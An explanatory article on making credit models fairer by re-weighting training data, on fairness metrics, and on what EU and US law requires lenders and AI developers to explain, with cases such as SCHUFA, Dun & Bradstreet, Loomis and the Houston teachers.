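# Legal demands for explanation and fairness methods that re-weight training data

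## What does it mean to make a model fairer through its training data, and what could be explained about it?

Re-weighting is a way to make a machine-learning model fairer by changing how much each training example counts. The examples' features and labels stay the same, as does the learning algorithm. For example, a lender might train a credit model on its own past decisions. Each record holds an applicant's income, debts and job history, along with the loan officer's decision. If the officers approved fewer women than men, a model that learns to imitate them will probably do the same. The lender can then give more weight to some past cases, such as those of women the officers approved, and retrain the model.

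*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes how a British medical school with many more applicants than places built a program to sort applications in the 1980s. The school used admission files from earlier years as training data. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selections had done so.

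Sex is a protected attribute here (A in the formulas below), meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it, as it does for characteristics such as race and age. Deleting the column for sex does not solve the problem because other columns often predict sex, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out.

### What a weight does

Training is a search for parameter values, θ, that make the model's errors small. A loss function ℓ scores how badly the model predicts the label of one example, and ordinary training minimises the average loss over all n examples. Re-weighted training minimises

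$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where x_i stands for the features of example i, y_i for its label and w_i for its weight. If every weight is 1, nothing has changed. A weight of 2 does the same to the sum as a second copy of the record, and a weight of 0 deletes the record. Suppose the lender has 400 past cases from women and the officers approved 100 of them. If the lender doubles the weight of those 100, the model trains as though the officers had approved 200 women out of 500, which is 40 per cent instead of 25.

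Group re-weighting gives the same weight to all examples that share a protected attribute and a label, so all approved women share one weight and all refused men share another. The standard method, by Kamiran and Calders, calculates these weights from counts alone. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, uses weights of this kind in the loss function. Instance-level re-weighting gives each example its own weight. Some methods calculate these weights with influence functions, formulas that estimate how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more or less. Others use data Shapley values, which average an example's contribution to a chosen score over all subsets of the other examples. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to find examples that push the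 model towards unfairness, then reduces their weights to between 0 and 1.

Re-weighting training examples changes the total error that training minimises, but it may barely change the finished model. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), standard neural networks trained with weight ratios of up to 256 to 1 responded to the weights early in training. After enough further training, most of the ratios gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect also fades in simple models when a straight line separates the classes perfectly, but lasts when it doesn't. Credit records rarely separate that cleanly, so the weights will probably matter if a lender uses a simple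 model.

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) distinguishes three ways to make a model fairer. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training objective (by adding a penalty for unfairness, for example), and post-processing adjusts the outputs of a finished model. Hardt and colleagues post-process by setting a separate approval threshold for each group. The lender must therefore know each applicant's sex when deciding, whereas re-weighting needs that information only during training.

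Re-weighting is usually classed as pre-processing, but influence-based weights are harder to classify because computing them requires first training a model. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, therefore count them as in-processing, while Yang and colleagues call their own influence method pre-processing. The label matters a little because Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver also hold that pre-processing is easier for legislators and other outsiders to understand. That advantage would help re-weighting, which does not clearly produce better results than other approaches. In Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark, which used synthetic data with added privacy protection, post-processing tended to give the steadier trade-off between fairness and predictive performance.

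### What counts as fairer

Write Ŷ = 1 when the model approves an applicant and Y = 1 when the applicant would repay. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups a and b:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, which here means equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

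Equalized odds requires this and also equal false positive rates, the approval rates among people who would default:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The three can differ, as in this example with invented numbers. The lender tests two models on 200 men and 200 women, and both models treat the men the same way.

| | Men, both models | Women, old model | Women, new model |
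|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 96 of 120 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 24 of 80 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Approved in all | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

The old model fails all three tests. The new one satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly but misses demographic parity by five points, because fewer of the women in this sample would repay. The lender would have to approve ten more women to close that gap, and then at least one of the two upper rows would no longer match.

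Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. It lets a lender choose carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ. In the table, a model that made no errors would approve 60 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. Both objections depend on Y being trustworthy. In the lender's training data, the label is a loan officer's verdict, so the true positive rate measures how often the model agrees with the officers' approvals. Equal opportunity therefore inherits any bias in those verdicts. Using repayment as the label helps only partly, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

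"Fairer" always means fairer by some metric, and no model can satisfy every metric. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) traces the discovery of this conflict to the public argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the tool's false positive rates differed by race, while other researchers showed that it passed different tests, such as predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be right equally often in each group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds more generally that existing interventions move unfairness from one metric to another and do not reduce it on all of them.

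A gap between groups can also shrink because the model gets worse for one of them. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested group re-weighting on simulated data, with medical prediction in mind. They argue that the method pushes towards demographic parity even when its user only wants to even out error rates. When a minority truly had the condition more often, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent improvement in parity came from this increase, while overall accuracy barely changed. The simulated labels were correct, but where a group's cases go unrecorded, the same weights might partly compensate for the missing records.

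Papers also use the same name for different fairness measures, so anyone comparing their results has to check the formulas first. Yang and colleagues use "equality of opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, but Hardt and colleagues meant something else by it. For equalized odds, Yang and colleagues average the absolute sizes of the two gaps, whereas the formula that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver print averages the signed gaps, so gaps of +20 and −20 points would cancel out and count as perfect fairness.

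Disparate impact is a US legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, close to what European law calls indirect discrimination. A lender that marks down every applicant with a career break could cause disparate impact on women without recording anyone's sex. Disparate treatment is the US term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute, close to direct discrimination in Europe. A lender that requires a higher score from women than from men engages in disparate treatment, regardless of how many of each it approves.

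One formal version of disparate impact, which Hardt and colleagues quote, compares approval rates as a ratio, with a threshold of 80 per cent. The old model in the table fails (40 divided by 60 is 67 per cent) and the new one passes with 92 per cent.

This area of law has just changed for American lenders. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to contain an "effects test", which Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes as a ban on neutral practices that do disproportionate harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in April 2026, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now carries a notice that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Disparate-impact liability still applies to mortgages under the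 Fair Housing Act and exists in some state laws, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued in federal court over the new rule on 29 October.

### The datasets behind the experiments

Most experiments on re-weighting use the same three datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) traced the datasets' origins in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. The sizes given here are from Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's experiments.

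- German Credit: 1,000 borrowers of a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, with a label for whether they paid every instalment on time.
- Adult: 48,842 people from a US population survey of March 1994, with a label for an income above 50,000 dollars.
- COMPAS: 5,278 defendants whom the COMPAS tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, with a label for re-arrest within two years.

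Researchers still use these old benchmarks. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts Adult in 48 of 95 studies, German Credit in 37 and COMPAS in 30. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds 120 tasks from newer US census data but also tests on the old three.

Sex is a bigger problem than age in German Credit. Fabris and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex, because one code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced. Papers still report results by sex on this dataset, including Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's, and Fabris and colleagues consider such results "noisy at best". The COMPAS label is also flawed, because it records arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. A method that outperforms others on these three datasets can improve a metric, but that doesn't show it would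 make a bank fairer.

### A decision, a model and a weighting

Suppose the lender has retrained its model, and the new model refuses a woman who applies today. She is the affected person, meaning the person the model makes a decision about, and she wants to know why the lender refused her. A regulator wants to know how the model treats women in general. An auditor at the lender has noticed that case 212, an old loan to a woman, had a weight of 1.6 in training, and wants to know why. These questions are about a decision, a model and a weighting, and even a complete answer to one does not answer the other two.

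The applicant might learn from a letter that her debts came to 45 per cent of her income and that the model would have approved her at 35 per cent. The old model in the table refuses 120 women. They could all get accurate letters like this, but none of the letters would include the figures 40 and 60 per cent.

The regulator's answer is the table itself, which contains nothing about this woman's debts or how the lender arrived at its model. Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and protected attribute, not on how the predictor was built. A lender that re-weighted its data and a lender that set a lower threshold for women could hand over identical tables, although only the second used sex when deciding.

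The lender might explain case 212 by saying that officers approved women less often than men, so it counted each approval of a woman 1.6 times. With group weights, that fully explains the number. It does not help the applicant, who is not in the training data. It also does not settle how the model behaves, because very different weights can produce practically the same neural network. Re-weighting can work on one algorithm and fail on another. Ionescu and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced the bias of a decision tree but did not make a nearest-neighbour classifier fairer.

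The weights shape the model, and the model produces the refusal. An influence score estimates part of that chain by estimating how much one training example changed a chosen quantity, for instance how much case 212 changed the approval gap between men and women. The lender's reason for acting on that gap rather than another is a matter of policy, which no score captures. Shapley values can cause confusion because researchers use them both to divide one prediction among an applicant's features, which bears on the applicant's question, and to divide a model's performance among its training examples, which bears on the auditor's.

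Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, whose own method FairShap derives weights from Shapley values, fault influence functions for "limited interpretability, which is increasingly a requirement by legal stakeholders". They call re-weighting in general "easily interpretable". That description seems to fit group weights best, since anyone who has the four counts (approved men, refused men, approved women and refused women) can recompute them. Together, these statements amount to a claim that weights from group counts are easier to interpret than influence-based weights, and that the difference matters legally.

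The claim is weakly supported. The FairShap paper calls the method interpretable because it assigns a number to each training example, but influence methods do that too. In the paper's own tests, the influence-based weights were all 0 or 1, meaning drop or keep. These are if anything easier to read than decimals, though they don't show why a given record was dropped. For the legal part of the claim, the paper cites two works, one on certifying and removing disparate impact and one on varieties of explanation under the law. "Legal stakeholders" is also a broad term that covers the refused applicant, the regulator and the judge in a discrimination suit, who may well want different things explained.

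## What does the law require to be explained, and to whom?

A refused applicant can ask for reasons under both European and American law. European law will also require the developers of some AI systems to describe those systems to the organisations that use them and to public authorities. None of these duties mentions weights on training data. A few are worded broadly enough to cover a weighting scheme, but none of those requires anyone to give information directly to the applicant.

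### The applicant and the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about what the processing means for them.

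These rules leave an apparent gap when a lender buys its scores from a credit agency. The agency doesn't decide whether to grant the loan, and the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with this situation in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the elements of the calculation and their weighting as trade secrets. It also pointed out that its clients made the lending decisions.

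The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost every case where the score was low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the bank would have to give her one but generally could not. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds the company even if the person never invokes it.

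The lender in the running example built its own model, so it owes the explanation itself.

### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. The agency provided nothing further, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

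The second court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that each factor had in her case
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value.

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

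The CJEU instead held that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in reaching the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The company cannot argue that its system is too complicated to explain. If the real profile differed from the one the company showed her, it must also explain the difference.

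The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. An example is the letter described earlier, in which the lender tells a woman that her debts came to 45 per cent of her income and that it would have approved her at 35. The Austrian court must decide whether such a statement is adequate for CK, so companies cannot assume that a counterfactual will always be enough. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), puts the standard a little more broadly than the corresponding sentence of the judgment, saying that the person must understand both which of her data the company used and how it used them. The press release is not binding, but the phrase "procedure and principles" also suggests that the company must provide more than a list of data.

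Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from explaining more. Under the judgment, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. CK may therefore never see the material that would let her verify her explanation, but an authority or a judge can check it for her. The CJEU also found an Austrian rule incompatible with the GDPR because it generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The judgment prompted the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, to write to the trade association for financial service providers about access requests in credit scoring.

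Counterfactuals can satisfy the Court's wording and still mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She gets a pay rise, saves for two years and applies again at 34. She assumes that the changes in her age and income don't matter and that saving more than the target could only help. She would probably be right if the bank used a simple model, but any of these assumptions can fail with a random forest, a common method that combines many decision trees. The bank's letter would include no warning of this.

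The paper proposes an explanation card that states the limits of its advice. In the paper's example, which uses a decision tree trained on a corrected version of the German Credit data, the card advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds only as long as she does not open a checking account, and that a change of job could alter the outcome. The GDPR does not explicitly require such a card. The CJEU tied the explanation to the applicant's ability to contest the decision already made, and a counterfactual that is true of that decision may serve this purpose even if it is poor advice for the next application.

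### The dispute over a right to explanation

Before 2025, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to have an individual decision explained. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. Article 22(3) lists the safeguards that a company must offer, and explanation is not one of them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued on these grounds that the right did not exist in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017).

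They also compared Article 15, which covers requests, with Articles 13 and 14, which use the same phrase, "the logic involved", for information a company must provide when it obtains someone's data. At that stage there is usually no decision to explain, so the phrase seems to refer to how the system works in general. Radtke answers in *Right to explanation* that an access request would then be pointless, since it would only return what the company already had to provide. Radtke adds that the CJEU had treated Article 15 as more specific than Articles 13 and 14 in an earlier case about the Austrian postal service. Selbst and Powles (2017) argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information has to be good enough for the person to use her other rights.

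The CJEU came close to that last argument in 2025. It reasoned that a person cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so Article 15(1)(h) must give her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The Court cited recital 71 in support but based the right on the article itself, which removes the objection that a preamble cannot create rights. Radtke considers the dispute finished "for the time being". The nature of the right to contest a decision and the amount of detail an applicant can demand remain open questions.

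The EU's July 2026 amendment of its AI rules changed the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR, which contains Article 22. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025. Among other things, the new wording would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The bill's outcome matters to anyone relying on the exact text of Article 22.

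None of this entitles the applicant to see the training weights. Her right concerns the use of her own data, and the weights belong to other people's records, which the lender processed before she applied. The word "weighting" appears in both judgments, but it refers there to how much each element of a person's profile counted towards their score. The woman behind case 212, the old loan with a weight of 1.6, is in a different position because her record was in the training data. She might argue that the 1.6 is personal data about her and ask for it, but nobody used that number to make a decision about her.

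### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains its own right to explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of a high-risk AI system. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and she considers the effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights adverse, she can ask the organisation to explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. High-risk systems include most of those listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as recruitment, education and policing. The list also includes credit scoring of individuals, except for systems that detect financial fraud.

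Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke concludes that it adds little after the 2025 judgment, because the GDPR now requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision. Article 86's requirement to explain the AI system's role may still go beyond the GDPR, especially where several systems interact.

The wording of the two rights suggests at least one difference in scope, although Radtke also sees no significant one. Article 22 of the GDPR requires a decision based *solely* on automated processing, while Article 86 requires only that the decision be based on the system's output. A loan officer may look at a score, interview the applicant and read her bank statements before refusing her. If the officer did not draw strongly on the score, SCHUFA does not help the applicant, but Article 86 might at least let her learn how much the score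 mattered.

It is hard to say whether she can use Article 86 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices moved to 2 August 2028. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on the wording it was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

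Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay its remedy.

The lender's better argument is probably Article 111(2). For high-risk systems already in service when the postponed chapter begins to apply, it exempts operators from all of the Act except its bans on certain practices, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the exemption would keep a private lender's current credit model outside Article 86 even after December 2027, until the lender significantly redesigns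 it. An applicant refused credit today would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### Specific reasons for American applicants

The American duty to explain is older and more concrete. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, the lender must name the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

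According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to describe how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. But it must name the factors that actually decided the application, even if she cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

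Choosing the principal reasons takes judgement. For scoring systems that award points, the commentary accepts more than one method. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. These methods can give different answers, as in this example with invented numbers.

| | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
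|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 22 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she lost the most points on length of residence (8 points against 5). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on income (20 against 12). A letter citing either reason would be acceptable, but neither letter would state how many more points she needed to get the loan. A European counterfactual would be more useful to her for that.

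The CFPB issued two circulars on how this duty applies to complex algorithms. In 2022, it took the position that an opaque model does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form when the true reason is not listed. Circulars are guidance, which the agency can withdraw without changing any rule. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of these two before citing them. The duty itself is in the Act, which neither the CFPB's guidance nor its 2026 change to Regulation B on disparate impact can repeal.

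An American refusal letter does not explain the weights on the training data either. If re-weighting made length of residence matter less in the new model, the letter will reflect that change, but it will not disclose that the lender re-weighted the data.

### What developers must tell deployers and authorities

The AI Act imposes further duties on the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market or into service. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and a lender that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer. The provider's further duties are in Articles 10, 11 and 13, which are all in the postponed part of the Act, so for credit scoring they start on 2 December 2027.

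**Article 13** covers what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions for use. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. For a credit model, that could mean reporting approval or error rates for women and for men.

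Another item on the list comes closer to covering weights, since it requires the instructions to include, when appropriate, specifications for the input data or "any other relevant information" about the training, validation and testing data. Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a vendor that re-weighted its training data by sex. The bank could argue that the re-weighting is relevant because it affects how well the data represent the bank's customers. The vendor could answer that the bank needs only the resulting performance figures to use the system properly. Both readings are possible, so Article 13 is a weak basis for demanding a weighting scheme.

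**Article 10(2)** is more direct. It requires the provider to manage its training data with practices suited to the system's purpose, and three of the items it says those practices must cover could apply to re-weighting.

The first is data preparation, "such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". The list doesn't mention weighting, but "such as" means it is not exhaustive. Group weights fit easily because the lender calculates them before training begins. Influence-based weights fit less well, so the disagreement over whether they are pre-processing or in-processing could have a small legal consequence.

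It probably doesn't need to, because the list continues. The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it finds. A lender that re-weights its data because officers approved too few women is taking such a measure, whichever method it uses to calculate the weights. The item on "relevant design choices" would cover the decision as well. (A new Article 4a governs when a provider may use special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, for this work.)

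Article 10(2) imposes a duty to act, but the duty to explain comes from **Article 11**, under which the provider must prepare technical documentation before the system goes into service and keep it up to date. The documentation has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 10, and give authorities the information they need to assess this "in a clear and comprehensive form".

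Annex IV lists the minimum contents, and several entries could lead to the weights:

- the methods and steps used to develop the system
- the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, including assumptions about the groups of people concerned
- "what the system is designed to optimise for"
- where relevant, the training techniques and data sets, including how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data
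- the metrics used to measure accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts, with signed and dated test reports.

The third entry may be the strongest, although it doesn't mention fairness. A lender that re-weighted its data and wrote only that its model minimises prediction error would omit the part of the formula it had deliberately changed. The design-choices entry would then call for the lender's reasons, for example that past approvals of women were too rare and that it aimed at equal opportunity.

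The annex requires a "general description" of the data sets and the logic of the algorithms, but does not seem to require a reason for each weight. The lender could arguably cover every entry in the list by describing how it calculated the weights, which fairness metric it chose and how the new model performed for each group, without mentioning case 212. An authority that wanted to know about case 212 would have to argue that it could not assess compliance otherwise. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms (those with fewer than 750 employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum). The files of all these companies may therefore contain even less.

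The documentation is for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that officially assess some systems. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce the law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain it through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. If the documentation does not show whether discrimination occurred, they can ask that authority to organise a test of the system. The applicant has no right to the documentation. She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but there is no guarantee that anyone there will read the documentation.

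For the next year, there may be no file documenting the weights. The exemption for systems already in service also applies here, so a lender that re-weights its data and deploys the new model now will not have to document the weights under the AI Act even in December 2027, unless it significantly changes the design after that. The discrimination and data protection rules still apply.

### Different laws, different explanations

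The claim that "legal stakeholders" require interpretability thus combines several duties with little in common. The FairShap paper supports it partly with Hacker and Passoth's *Varieties of AI Explanations Under the Law* (2022), which distinguishes several kinds of transparency. Enabling transparency gives people information they can act on. The main example is the GDPR, which requires that people be informed so that they can exercise their rights. Technical transparency concerns how well a system works, and protective transparency guards against harm. Hacker and Passoth find both in contract, tort and banking law. Their paper supports the view that the law often demands explanations, but not that one interpretable method would satisfy all the demands.

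In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz and colleagues compare the properties explanations need under data protection law, product safety and liability law, and the duty of company managers to check advice for plausibility before relying on it. They find that each legal basis requires different properties, and that existing explanation methods do not fully meet the requirements of any of them. The biggest shortcomings are in correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model does, and in estimates of how confident one can be in the explanation.

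With re-weighting, an applicant and an authority need very different explanations. The applicant needs a short, accurate account of one refusal and would gain nothing from a list of 10,000 weights. An authority examining bias needs the weighting rule, the reasons for choosing it and the results by group. A table of weights might help it check the lender's calculations, but only if the lender has also kept the data and the code. The FairShap paper's requirement that weights be interpretable is closest to what the authority needs. The legal text on this point requires clear documentation of a process but doesn't specify how simple that process must be.

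The table sorts the duties by recipient and by what each one covers. The entries on weighting are based on the wording of the AI Act, not on court decisions.

| Duty | Recipient | Decision, model or weighting? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), with Article 22 | Affected person, on request | The decision, and the model as far as needed to explain it |
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Affected person, without a request | The model, in general terms |
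| AI Act Article 86 | Affected person, on request | The decision, and the AI system's role in it |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refused applicant | The decision |
| AI Act Article 13 | Deployer | The model; the weighting only if it counts as relevant information about the training data |
| AI Act Article 10(2) | Nobody directly | The weighting, as data preparation or bias mitigation |
| AI Act Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities and notified bodies | The model and the weighting method, but probably not each weight |

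## Why do accountability debates call for explanation, and can certification replace it?

The duties in the last section assume that whoever owes an explanation can give one. In two American cases, a private company kept its scoring method secret, and the public body that used the scores did not know how they worked. The people affected relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes someone's liberty or property. This guarantee does not bind private lenders, but both courts had to decide what a person needs to challenge a score.

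### A prison sentence and a teaching job

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores as one reason for refusing probation. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not learn how the tool had weighed the facts about him. He argued that he therefore had no way to show that the scores were wrong.

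The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The sentencing report had listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his number of past arrests (12). The court held that he could check these and could argue that other facts made the COMPAS scores inaccurate. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

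The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must include warnings that the company keeps its weighting secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals. It must also mention research on whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but still can't work out how far off a particular score is.

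The secrecy also got in the way of the court's reasoning. Loomis objected to COMPAS's use of his sex, which he thought it counted as a risk factor. The state thought the tool only compared men with other men, and neither side could prove its claim. The court approved the use of sex anyway because it believed this made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, and she thought the court was wrong to refuse. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

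Teachers in Houston got further in challenging the scores used to rate them. Their school district based the ratings partly on students' progress in standardised tests, which it measured with software from the company SAS. In the early years, student performance made up half of a teacher's overall rating. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with much more access than any teacher had.

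In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to rule for the school district without a trial on the teachers' main claim, that they had no fair chance to challenge their scores. An appeal court had once sided with two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test, because they could not have their urine samples retested. The judge thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect. Each score depended on the others, so correcting one teacher's data could change every score in the school district. A teacher would need everyone's data to check her own score, and the school district had said it would not promptly correct a mistake because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis.

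The judge dismissed the teachers' other claims. One was that the scores measured teaching so badly that using them was irrational, but the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". It therefore allowed a poor measure, but probably not one that nobody could check. The judge added that the right remedy would be to drop the policy, not to force disclosure of the trade secrets.

The claim about procedure never went to trial because the parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers says the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, since the district has no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

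The two results probably differ because the scores had more influence on the decisions in Houston. In Wisconsin, the score was one factor among several, and Loomis could check facts that went into it. In Houston, the evidence suggested that teachers lost their jobs because of low scores, and the teachers could not check even the inputs.

The Houston teachers needed a way to check that their scores were accurate, and a simple account of the method would not have given them one. The judge considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method, from the right data and with properly tested software. By contrast, the Austrian phone customer CK has a right to an explanation she can follow, but she may not have access to the material that would verify it.

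### A test that ignores the algorithm

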